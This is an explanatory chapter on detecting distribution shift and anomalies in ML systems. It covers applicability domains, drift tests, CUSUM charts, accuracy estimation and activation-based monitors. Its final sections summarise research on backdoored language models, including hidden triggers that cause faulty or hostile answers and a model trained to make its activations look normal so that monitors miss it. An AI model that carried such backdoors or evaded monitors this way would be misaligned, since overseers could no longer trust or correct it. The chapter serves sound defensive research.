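Hodge and colleagues distinguish two broad ways in which the data in use can move away from the training data. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, when a network trained on daytime images is used at night, the images are darker but a stop sign still means "stop". If x is the input and y the right answer, p(x) changes while p(y|x) does not.

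A semantic shift changes the content or its meaning. It may introduce a new kind of object, such as a road sign that doesn't belong to any of the classifier's classes. Hodge and colleagues treat this as a label shift. In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. If a regulator tightens its definition of "toxic", some chemicals previously classed as harmless are reclassified as toxic, although their molecules haven't changed. No check on inputs can detect a pure concept shift, because the input distribution, p(x), is unchanged.

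The two kinds of shift need different remedies. If mud on the lens blurs a familiar sign, the car can slow down until it gets a clearer image, and someone can clean the lens. Cleaning the lens doesn't help if the network has never learned the sign. The table lists causes from the review that an engineer can look for.

| Cause | Example | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in hardware or software | A camera blurs its images, or one module works in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit | Covariate |
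| Harsher conditions than planned | More rain or fog than the designers expected | Covariate |
| Gaps in the training data | Cases too rare, dangerous or expensive to collect | Either |
| Use in a new place | An owner imports a car designed for US roads into the UK | Covariate |
| A new job | A hospital's cleaning robot starts delivering medical supplies | Semantic |
| Different people to deal with | A robot that worked with staff now works with patients | Both |
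| A new context | A car takes a tunnel because its usual bridge has closed | Either or both |

The last column is only a guide, because one cause can produce both kinds of shift. The imported car, for example, will meet unfamiliar road layouts and signs that its network has no class for.

### Checking one input

The most direct check compares the current conditions with the operational design domain. If a car's domain excludes heavy rain, a one-line rule can hand control back to the driver when the rain sensor's reading gets too high. Monitors for runway detectors can use the aircraft's position in the same way. Anyone can read and test such a rule, but it only covers conditions that somebody thought to list and that an instrument can measure. The rain rule, for example, won't detect a new design of road sign.

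A range check rejects inputs whose simple properties, such as an image's size or average brightness, fall outside the range in the training data. It is good at catching broken sensors and wrong file formats but much worse at detecting unusual content. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) tried to separate chest X-rays from other medical images using measures of texture and the average, spread and shape of the distribution of pixel values. These statistics were not enough, even though a person would see the difference at once.

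Separate ranges also miss odd combinations. A height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg may each be within the range for adult patients, but few patients have both. The Mahalanobis distance takes such relationships into account:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of properties, μ is their average in the training data, and S describes how much each property varies and how the properties vary together. Suppose height and weight have a correlation of 0.8. A patient who is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. A patient who is equally tall but two standard deviations below average in weight has a distance of 6.3. Separate range checks on height and weight, set at three standard deviations, would pass both patients.

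For images, engineers often use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. They train it on normal data and measure the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. They hope unfamiliar inputs will have larger errors, because training never adjusted the network to rebuild them.

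Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, use a simple example to show how an autoencoder can fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Every normal point in their data has two equal coordinates, such as (0.2, 0.2) or (0.9, 0.9). One number is enough to describe such a point, so a simple autoencoder can store the average of the two coordinates and output it twice. It turns (0.6, 0.4) into (0.5, 0.5), a mean squared error of 0.01, but reproduces (100, 100) perfectly, even though that point is far from the training data. A cut-off of 0.005 would therefore reject the nearby point and accept the distant one. Bouman and Heskes prove that linear autoencoders in general can fail this way, and they found similar failures in non-linear ones trained on tabular data and real images.

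Zamzmi and colleagues had mixed results with autoencoders. They compared each image's compressed representation with the average for normal images, rather than using the reconstruction error, and flagged the image if the similarity was more than three standard deviations from its usual value. This flagged 91.2% of the images that weren't chest X-rays in one task, but only 1.4% of the unfamiliar images in another, where the normal images were horizontal CT slices and the unfamiliar ones were slices in other directions. A supervised network flagged 98.5% of the unfamiliar CT slices and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the normal ones, but it had trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of slices it was supposed to find. An assessor should ask which unfamiliar inputs the developer tested, and whether the detector was trained on any like them.

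### The applicability domain of a toxicity predictor

Chemists have the same problem when they use a model to predict the toxicity of a new substance. They compute an applicability domain, which is the range of substances for which they consider the model's predictions reliable. Regulators ask for one too. Two common methods for computing it use leverage and similarity.

Leverage measures how far a chemical lies from the centre of the training data, and is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. Way2Drug, a website with tools for predicting the effects of drugs, gives the formula:

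h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

In this formula, x is the list of the new chemical's descriptors, such as its size, and X is a table of the same descriptors with one row per training chemical. Way2Drug calculates the leverage of every training chemical and by default sets the warning level at the 99th percentile of those values. Another common rule is to set it at three times the average leverage.

Suppose a model has 50 training chemicals and two uncorrelated descriptors, fat solubility (s) and size (z). The developer rescales both so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and adds a constant 1 to each list. The formula then reduces to

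h = (1 + s² + z²) / 50

The average leverage of the training chemicals is 3/50 = 0.06, so the second rule gives a warning level of 0.18. Chemical A has s = 1 and z = −1, so its leverage is 0.06 and it is inside the domain. Chemical B has s = 3 and z = 2, so its leverage is 14/50 = 0.28 and it is outside. Leverages and warning levels are meaningful only for the training set they were calculated from. *An integrated quantitative structure and mechanism of action-activity relationship model*, which predicts how strongly chemicals bind to a protein in human blood, uses a warning level of 0.438, so a leverage of 0.28 would be acceptable there.

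The similarity method compares the molecules' structures directly. *Explainable Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models for Predicting TAS2R-Bitter Molecule Interactions* (2024) describes the steps for a model of bitter taste:

1. Turn every molecule into a fingerprint, a list of 1,024 zeros and ones that record which small arrangements of atoms it contains.
2. Compare the new molecule with each training molecule by dividing the number of ones they share by the number of positions where at least one of them has a one.
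3. Average the five highest similarities.
4. Accept the molecule if this average is above a threshold, chosen by looking at the same averages for the training and test molecules.

If chemical A's fingerprint has 40 ones, a training molecule's has 44, and they share 30, the similarity is 30/(40 + 44 − 30) = 0.56. Suppose A's five highest similarities are 0.56, 0.52, 0.47, 0.44 and 0.41, and chemical B's are 0.31, 0.27, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.21. With a threshold of 0.35, the two methods agree.

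| | Chemical A | Chemical B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 0.06 | 0.28 | At most 0.18 |
| Average similarity | 0.48 | 0.25 | At least 0.35 |
| Verdict | Inside | Outside | |

Lowering the similarity threshold to 0.24 would bring B inside the domain without any change to B or the model. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) applies different thresholds to 18,992 computer-generated molecules, all with a predicted probability above 0.99 on its odour model. At a threshold of 0.2465, derived from the training data, 93.0% of the molecules are inside the domain, compared with 68.5% at 0.35 and 55.7% at 0.40. An assessor who reads that a chemical is "within the applicability domain" therefore needs to know the threshold and how the developer chose it.

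### Familiar structures and accurate predictions

Both methods measure distance from the training data, but the user wants to know where the model is right. In *A framework for categorizing sources of uncertainty in in silico toxicology methods*, Achar, Firman and colleagues (2024) identify the assumption connecting the two: chemicals with similar structures have similar toxic effects. This is often true, but a small change in structure can greatly change toxicity. For example, the acetate in vinegar is harmless, but replacing one of its hydrogen atoms with fluorine produces fluoroacetate, a rat poison.

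A deep model learns its own way of comparing molecules. Two chemicals with very different fingerprints may produce nearly the same activations in its later layers, and the model may predict both well. It may also treat two chemicals with similar fingerprints quite differently. A developer who computes the applicability domain from fingerprints is therefore measuring similarity differently from the model.

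Leverage can fail to flag an unfamiliar chemical. If half of the training chemicals are small, half are large and none are in between, a medium-sized chemical lies at the centre of the data and gets the lowest possible leverage, even though the model was never trained on anything like it. A chemical with an entirely new structure can also get a low leverage if its solubility and size are ordinary.

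Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026), in *ToxLens*, measured how well similarity to the training data tracks accuracy for a deep model that predicts 11 kinds of toxicity. They split the data by groups of related molecules to keep near-copies of the training molecules out of the test data. The AUC on the test chemicals averaged 0.83 across the 11 kinds. The model separated toxic from harmless chemicals better, and was better calibrated, when the chemicals resembled those in the training data. Similarity is therefore a useful clue to reliability, and Strømme and colleagues report it separately from the model's own uncertainty. But this is a trend across many chemicals, so the model may still be right about an unfamiliar chemical or wrong about a familiar one.

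A strict domain excludes the chemicals for which predictions would be most useful. The study of odorants found that the share of molecules inside the domain fell steadily as their structures became more novel. Laboratories are least likely to have data on the most novel molecules.

The domain can instead be defined by the model's measured errors. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) labels cases held out of training as inside or outside the domain according to several criteria, including the size of the prediction error and the quality of the model's uncertainty estimate. A second model then learns to predict this label for new cases. This comes closer to the model scope, but it needs enough held-out cases from unfamiliar regions, where data are scarce.

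### Comparing two batches

Checking inputs one at a time can miss a change in their mix. For example, dusk images might make up 20% of a traffic-sign classifier's training data but 50% of the images it receives this month. Each dusk image is familiar, so none should trigger an alarm, but the classifier's overall accuracy may have fallen.

A two-sample test compares a batch of reference data with a batch of recent data and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. For a single property, such as brightness, engineers often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. At each brightness value, it compares the share of images in each batch that are darker than that value. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If the largest gap occurs where 70% of the reference images and 50% of the recent ones are darker, the statistic is 0.20.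 With 100 images in each batch, a gap above about 0.19 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so a gap of 0.20 counts as a change. With 50 images in each, the limit is about 0.27, so the same gap would not count as a change.

For images or other inputs with many properties, a common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a function k that measures the similarity of two inputs:

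MMD² = average k within batch 1 + average k within batch 2 − 2 × average k between the batches

If the average similarity is 0.6 both for pairs within each batch and for pairs drawn from different batches, the result is zero. If the average for pairs from different batches is only 0.5, the result is 0.2. To find out whether 0.2 is large, a program can mix the two batches, split them at random many times, and count how often a split gives at least 0.2.

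In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues applied this test to 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The best version, which combined an autoencoder's representation of the images with the outputs of a disease classifier, detected the first wave after a delay. The classifier's average AUC hardly changed over the same period, so tracking AUC alone would have missed an obvious change in the patients.

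Kore and colleagues also altered the mix of patients artificially. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but missed increases in patients over 65 until they reached 30%, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The test detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 images per batch, but never came close with 500. A large hospital might take 4,000 chest X-rays in a few days, but a small clinic would need months, and by then the warning might be too late to help.

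Large samples create the opposite problem, because the test can detect differences too small to matter. Repeated testing also causes false alarms. If an engineer runs an independent test every day with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 60 days is 95%, even if the data never change.

### The cumulative-sum chart

Small changes that persist are difficult to see in a single day's data. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories have long used for quality control, adds up the daily differences from normal:

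S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − μ₀ − k)

Here x_i is the reading on day i, μ₀ is the normal reading, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The total never falls below zero, and the chart signals when the total exceeds a threshold h. Suppose a check on single inputs normally raises 10 alarms a day but starts raising 14. With an allowance of 2 and a threshold of 9, the total grows by 14 − 10 − 2 = 2 each day.

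| Day | Alarms | Running total | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 14 | 4 | No |
| 3 | 14 | 6 | No |
| 4 | 14 | 8 | No |
| 5 | 14 | 10 | Yes |

A simpler chart would signal only when one day's count was more than three standard deviations above normal. If the alarms occur independently, the standard deviation is about 3.2, so the limit is between 19 and 20 alarms, and a steady 14 would never reach it. However, a lasting rise to 12 alarms a day adds nothing to the CUSUM chart's total on average, because the allowance cancels the increase.

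To detect decreases, engineers keep a second total that adds the allowance instead of subtracting it and never rises above zero. The chart signals when this total falls below −h. Zamzmi and colleagues give half a standard deviation as the usual allowance and four standard deviations as the usual threshold. If daily readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, a chart that tracks both increases and decreases with these settings produces a false alarm about once every 168 days. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes.

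Zamzmi and colleagues, most of whom work at FDA, simulated a clinic that receives 100 CT images a day. Up to 1% of the images were slices in the wrong direction in the first month, and 3% to 5% were in the second. A CUSUM chart of the images' average daily similarity to the training data signalled two days after the change. A three-standard-deviation chart signalled on day 34, but most later days fell back within its limits because averaging 100 images hides a few odd ones. In a similar simulation that mixed children's X-rays with adult ones, the signal also came quickly, but there were false alarms before the change.

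Detecting an unusual input doesn't identify what made it unusual. Zamzmi and colleagues warn that the children's X-rays may have stood out because of the equipment or the hospital rather than the patients' age. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CheXstray, a system that combines the scanner's records, the model's predicted probabilities and a compressed version of the image into one measure of drift. If an engineer can also look at each source separately, it should be easier to tell a new scanner from a new kind of patient.

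A signal that the data have changed doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats decline over time as a risk rather than a certainty. It discusses a study that found a decline in 91% of 128 combinations of models and data sets, but notes that this doesn't mean 91% of pathology tools will get worse. It recommends investigating the cause of a shift before deciding whether to retrain the model.

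### Estimating accuracy before the right answers arrive

The obvious response to an alarm is to measure the model's accuracy again, but the right answers may take weeks or months to arrive. In the meantime, engineers can estimate it from older labelled data. Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones:

estimated accuracy = Σ w(x_i) · c_i / Σ w(x_i), with w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

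Here c_i is 1 if the model was right on old case i and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the traffic-sign classifier was right on 760 of the 800 daylight images and 140 of the 200 dusk images in its labelled reference data, an accuracy of 90%. This month half of the images are from dusk, so each old daylight image gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each old dusk image a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimated accuracy for this month is (760 × 0.625 + 140 × 2.5)/1,000 = 82.5%.

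As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, this requires p(y|x) to stay the same, so it works for a covariate shift but not for a concept shift. The chosen properties must also capture whatever affects accuracy. If dirt on the lens darkens the midday images, a program that weights by brightness will treat them as dusk images and estimate their accuracy at 70%, whatever the real figure is. If the old data contain no night images, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

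*AutoEval Done Right* (2024) tested weighting on everyday photographs, using a deliberately skewed labelled sample. Without weights, the confidence intervals for the model's performance contained the true value less often than they should have, and weighting corrected this. However, the method assumes that the exact ratio of new to old probabilities is known, and an engineer with a deployed system has to estimate it.

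Another method estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If the model is calibrated and its average confidence on this month's images is 0.83, its accuracy should be about 83%. But *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on one dataset frequently lose that calibration under covariate shift. The estimate is therefore least reliable when the inputs have shifted, which is when the engineer most needs it.

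A small sample of fresh labels avoids all these assumptions. If people label 100 randomly chosen images from this month, the measured accuracy will usually be within about 8 percentage points of the true accuracy, which is close enough to detect a serious decline. For a planned change of equipment, *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* suggests a simpler test, in which the laboratory runs some of the same slides through the old and new systems and compares the model's outputs. This test doesn't need labels, but the old system must still be available and already validated.

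### New scanners at the Mayo Clinic

Published accounts of monitoring in real use are rare. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Together, the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. One of them, a segmentation model that runs about 159 times a week, outlines arteries in the head and neck on CT scans so that specialists can produce 3D images.

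During 2024 this model failed to produce any output more and more often. Specialists then had to outline the arteries from scratch, and the median time for a case rose from 19 minutes to 44. They reported many of the failures, but each looked different and no pattern emerged. The running average of the failure rate also stayed below 5% while the monthly rate climbed.

The team found the cause only when it analysed the accumulated failures in its annual review. Many came from new photon-counting scanners, but the developers had trained the model only on images from an older type. A chi-square test, which compares counts between groups, gave a statistic of 2,799.70 for the difference in failures between the two types of scanner. Chance alone would rarely produce a value above about 4. Further analysis showed that the model failed because of the large images and thin slices the new scanners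 often produced, not because of the scanners themselves.

The team responded by adding a range check that stops images larger than 512 × 512 pixels, or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, from going to the model. This also saved time, because the program had often worked on a large image for over an hour before it failed. Meanwhile, developers began work on another model that could handle the new scanners' images.

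These numbers measure a change in the inputs and in the rate of technical failure, not a loss of accuracy. The failure rate counts missing outputs, so it would not have included a complete-looking outline that leaves out part of an artery. Cook and colleagues rely on people to find such errors. For three of the segmentation algorithms, the clinic saves the outlines that specialists have corrected so the team can compare them with the originals and check whether errors correlate with particular scanner settings.

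## Detecting unusual activity inside the network

A model may leave out part of an artery when it outlines an ordinary scan, and the outline can still look complete. A check on inputs would miss this error because nothing about the scan is unusual. Engineers can also compare the network's activations for that scan with its activations for scans it handled well. They can do this without knowing what each unit represents, which is useful because superposition makes many units hard to interpret.

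The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a trusted set of cases that the network handles correctly.
2. Run the network on them and record the activations in one or more layers, often near the output.
3. Describe the normal range of these activations.
4. Raise an alarm when the activations for a new case fall outside that range.

Detectors differ mainly in how they describe the normal range.

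### Drawing a box around normal activations

The simplest description is a minimum and a maximum for each unit. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, record these limits separately for each class that a classifier can output. Let a_i be the activation of unit i for a new case, and let l_i and u_i be the lowest and highest values of that unit in the trusted cases of the predicted class. The monitor accepts the output if

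l_i ≤ a_i ≤ u_i for every unit i

Together the limits form a box with one dimension per unit. In an example with two units, the trusted cases of one class have activations from 0 to 0.04 for the first unit and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. A new case with activations of 0.02 and 0.35 is inside the box. A case with activations of 0.20 and 0.35 is outside, so the monitor rejects the classification regardless of its softmax confidence.

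If a class's activations form two separate groups, a single box also covers the empty space between them. Henzinger and colleagues therefore group similar activations first and draw a box around each group. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) adds a way to measure how much empty space this removes.

To test the boxes, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a data set and then ran them on images from all the classes. Checking an image took less than a millisecond. A softmax cut-off did poorly when the network had learned only a few classes, because the network often gave unfamiliar images a confidence close to 1. The monitor caught more digits from untrained classes when it checked several layers and accepted an image only if it was inside a box in each one.

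False alarms arise in two ways. A case just outside a box suggests that the box is too tight, and the developer can enlarge it. In one test with handwritten digits, enlarging the boxes by about 9% would have removed all the false alarms. A case far outside suggests that the data used to build the boxes contained nothing like it, and the developer can fix this by adding more data.

### Measuring distance from normal activations

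A box ignores how units vary together. The Mahalanobis distance, which the previous section applied to patients' height and weight, takes this into account. For activations, the average μ and the measure of variation S in its formula come from the trusted cases. Suppose two units have activations a₁ and a₂, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The formula then reduces to

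D² = (a₁² − 1.8·a₁a₂ + a₂²) / 0.19

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both an ordinary distance of 2.83 from the average, and a box from −3 to 3 on each axis would accept both, but their Mahalanobis distances are very different.

| Activations | D² | D |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 4.21 | 2.05 |
| (2, −2) | (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80 | 8.94 |

The two units usually rise and fall together, so the trusted cases spread widely along the diagonal through (2, 2), with a standard deviation of 1.38. In the direction of (2, −2), the standard deviation is only 0.32. Dividing 2.83 by each unrounded standard deviation gives the same two distances. If the activations follow a normal distribution, about 12% of normal cases have a distance above 2.05, but practically none have one above 8.94.

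Typical distances grow with the number of units and are around 10 for 100 units, so the developer should set the cut-off using held-back trusted cases. The formula also needs more trusted cases than units, or S has no inverse. A layer of a language model can have thousands of units, so engineers often keep only the main directions in which the activations vary.

The Mahalanobis distance works best when the trusted activations form a single oval cloud, or one cloud per class. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that the activations of their classifier failed a statistical test for this shape. They instead measured the distance to nearby trusted cases:

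r_k(z) = ‖z − z_(k)‖, with z = a / ‖a‖

The first step scales each list of activations to length 1, and z_(k) is the scaled list of the k-th nearest trusted case. For example, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6), so the scaled lists are 0.28 apart. (5, 0) becomes (1, 0), which is 0.89 from (0.6, 0.8). Scaling discards the overall strength of the activations, so (6, 8) also becomes (0.6, 0.8).

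In their test with ten classes of photograph, Sun and colleagues used the 50th nearest case, so a single odd image in the trusted set could not make a similar new image look normal. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) explains how to set the cut-off from a chosen false-alarm rate. The developer calculates the same distance for every reference case and sorts the results from smallest to largest. With 1,000 cases and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 950th distance.

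The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each detector wrongly accepted in the ten-class test when its cut-off was set to accept 95% of the familiar images.

| Unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Scenes (iSUN) | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 83.5% | 47.8% |
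| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% |

The nearest-neighbour distance was better on average, but the Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five sets. A developer who had tested only on house numbers would have chosen the Mahalanobis distance, which accepted more than four-fifths of the Places365 scenes. Changing how the network was trained made a larger difference than changing the formula. When Sun and colleagues retrained it to give images of the same class similar activations, the nearest-neighbour average fell to 11.1%, and a version of the Mahalanobis method averaged 16.5%.

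### Flagging an output produced for an unusual reason

A network can also do something unusual with an image that looks ordinary. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of a network with two ways of reaching the answer "aeroplane". It usually responds to features such as wings, but someone has tampered with its training so that it gives the same answer whenever the image contains a checkerboard pattern. Security researchers call this planted behaviour a backdoor, and the pattern that activates it a trigger. If the checkerboard appears on a photograph of an aeroplane, the answer is correct even if the network reached it through the backdoor.

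Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that the network produced for unusual internal reasons. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the idea in 2022. The detector doesn't have to identify the reason, which avoids the hardest part of mechanistic interpretability. Someone can investigate the flagged case or discard the output.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea on the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. In the original addition task, as Keenan and colleagues describe it, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 makes 36.

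Johnston and colleagues fitted the detectors on easy questions with four of the names that called for correct answers, then tested the detectors on hard questions with twelve other names from each group. This resembles supervising a model when you can check its easy answers but need help with the hard ones. An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name. Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks.

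The researchers measured success by AUROC (another name for the AUC), which is 1 if every faulty-rule case gets a higher anomaly score than every normal one and about 0.5 for guessing. One offline detector, which used the unlabelled test cases as well as the trusted ones, combined the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along the direction in which the test cases varied most compared with the trusted ones. Its mean AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The plain Mahalanobis distance, which used only the trusted cases, averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The researchers excluded tasks on which a model had not learned the faulty rule, so the averages for the two models may cover different tasks.

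Results for single tasks varied far more, as these examples show.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

In the population task, the right answers were mostly "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones. This flaw affected both models, so it can't fully explain why detection worked on Mistral and failed on Llama. The sentiment result is more worrying because Llama had clearly learned to use the faulty rule there, yet the average detector did little better than guessing.

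Where detection worked, it did not depend on the answer being wrong. The best offline detector still had a mean AUROC of 0.926 on Mistral for questions where the two methods agreed, such as 12 + 14 = 50, which both methods label false. It was therefore detecting some difference in how the model processed the question, although that difference might partly reflect the kind of name in the prompt.

Combining several detectors may not help much. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a method that compares how crowded the activations are around each case. If one fails on a task, the other probably fails too.

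### Influence functions as a measure of similarity

Someone who knows about a detector that uses activations can train a model to evade it. Keenan and colleagues therefore looked for a signal that doesn't use them. They ask whether small changes to the network's parameters affect a new case the same way they affect trusted ones.

Their method comes from influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much a single training example affects a model. The classical calculation requires the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is impractical for a large network. Keenan and colleagues approximate it by sampling:

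1. Start from the finished network and change its parameters slightly, many times over. Each step combines random noise, a correction that keeps performance on trusted data good, and a pull back towards the original parameters.
2. After each step, record the network's loss (its error measure) on every trusted case and on the new case. The right answer for the new case is unknown, so measure the loss against the network's own original answer.
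3. Calculate the correlation between the new case's losses and those of each trusted case.
4. Average the correlations, and flag the new case if the average is low.

In symbols, the basic score is

score(x) = average over trusted cases z of corr_w[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

Here w stands for the changing parameters, ℓ for the loss, and ŷ for the original answer to the new case x. A made-up example with four changed versions of a network shows how it works.

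| Case | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Correlation with trusted case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| New case A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| New case B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The changes that disturb the trusted case also disturb case A, so the network probably processes the two in a similar way. Case B seems to depend on something else. In theory, a backdoor should stand out as case B does, because if it relied on parameters that matter for normal answers, it would tend to damage those answers and ordinary tests would expose it.

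The method did well on planted backdoors. Across 25 combinations of attack and image data set, its best version for judging images as they arrive had an average defence score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. The score runs from 0 to 1, where doing nothing scores 0.5 and stopping the attack without losing accuracy scores higher. For each detection method, Keenan and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the highest score, which a user facing an unknown attack could not do. The advantage was smaller (0.63 against 0.59) when only 0.1% of the training data contained the trigger.

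For language models, the new method's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test. In the hardest natural case, the model produced a hostile reply if a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.982 on this case, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.554. In another test, the researchers trained a model to make its activations look normal during the planted behaviour. The new method still separated the cases perfectly, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660.

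The method's main drawback is that it is slow. On a language model with about 2 billion parameters, it took about 12 seconds per case, compared with 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations. Checking 10,000 answers would take 33 hours instead of 17 minutes. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took 26 seconds per case. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector to select suspicious cases and this method to check them. That saves time, but any unusual case the faster detector misses would not get the second check.

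The method's results are also less impressive outside its main use. On one standard test of unfamiliar photographs, it had an AUROC of 0.865, below the nearest-neighbour method's 0.906. It separated the correct and faulty rules perfectly on a version of the addition task, but the trusted and test questions in that version were equally hard, so this result doesn't show that it would solve the problem Johnston and colleagues set.

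### Harmless novelty and familiar mistakes

All these detectors assume that harmful errors produce unusual activity inside the network. But a network can make a harmful error without unusual activity, or show unusual activity when its answer is correct. Suppose a runway detector receives 10,000 images, 500 of which show a new style of runway marking. It gets 50 of those 500 wrong, along with 95 of the 9,500 familiar images. A monitor flags every image with the new markings and a random 5% of the rest.

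| Images | Flagged | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with new markings | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| 9,500 familiar | 475 | about 5 | about 90 |
| Total | 975 | about 55 | about 90 |

The monitor detects novelty perfectly, but about 94% of its alarms are false and it misses most of the errors. If the false alarms lead operators to ignore the monitor, they will also miss the errors it does catch.

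Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested whether familiar errors look unusual in a real network. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on ordinary photographs to find people, and called an image unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person. They then fitted three unfamiliarity detectors, including the nearest-neighbour method, on the internal activations for safe images. These detectors barely separated safe images from unsafe ones, with AUROCs between 0.525 and 0.543.

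The assumption held up better on strange images, such as cartoons, sketches and tattoos, where the nearest-neighbour AUROC rose to 0.689. Unfamiliarity is therefore some evidence of danger when conditions change, but it was almost useless for finding the people this detector missed under familiar conditions.

### Learning to predict missed people

Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a monitor on examples of the failure itself. It uses YOLOv8's activations and the output of DINO, a general-purpose image network that learned from unlabelled pictures. The monitor converts each into a list of 64 numbers, e₁ and e₂, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

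s = (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ ‖e₂‖)

A score near 1 means the image is probably safe. Training adjusts the conversion so that the lists align on safe images and diverge on unsafe ones, while YOLOv8 and DINO stay unchanged. The researchers used 90% of their 64,115 labelled photographs for training and the rest to set the cut-off.

On new photographs of the same kind, the monitor separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.929. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the images, and 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The monitor only rejects images and doesn't find the missed people, so the system still needs a fallback such as slowing down. A car that had to slow down for half of all images would be of little use, but Zimmermann and colleagues don't report what share the monitor rejected.

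Most of the improvement seems to come from combining the two networks' information with labelled failures. A monitor that used the same labels but only DINO's output reached 69.1%. When the researchers kept both sources but replaced the similarity score with an ordinary small network, the monitor reached 83.7%, almost as good as the full method. An image is labelled unsafe even if only one person in a crowd is missed, so part of the monitor's success may come from recognising crowded scenes.

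The gain was much smaller in unfamiliar conditions. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across all six unusual types of image, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. These results don't support the claim in the paper's conclusion of about 85% on new types of image as well. On sketches, two of the unfamiliarity detectors did better than the new monitor. A developer with enough labelled failures could reasonably use both kinds of monitor, one for known weaknesses and one for new conditions.

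*Prophecy* (2025) also uses examples of failure. The tool learns one set of rules about activations that accompany correct answers and another about those that accompany wrong ones. It labels a new output "correct" or "incorrect" according to which kind of rule the output's activations satisfy more often, and "uncertain" if there is a tie.

### Errors that become part of normal behaviour

A detector fitted only on trusted cases can't flag a fault that those cases contain. Henzinger and colleagues prove this for their box-based monitor, which always accepts any input used to build it. They leave out training images that the network misclassified, which keeps those errors from enlarging the boxes, but images that the network classified correctly for a bad reason remain.

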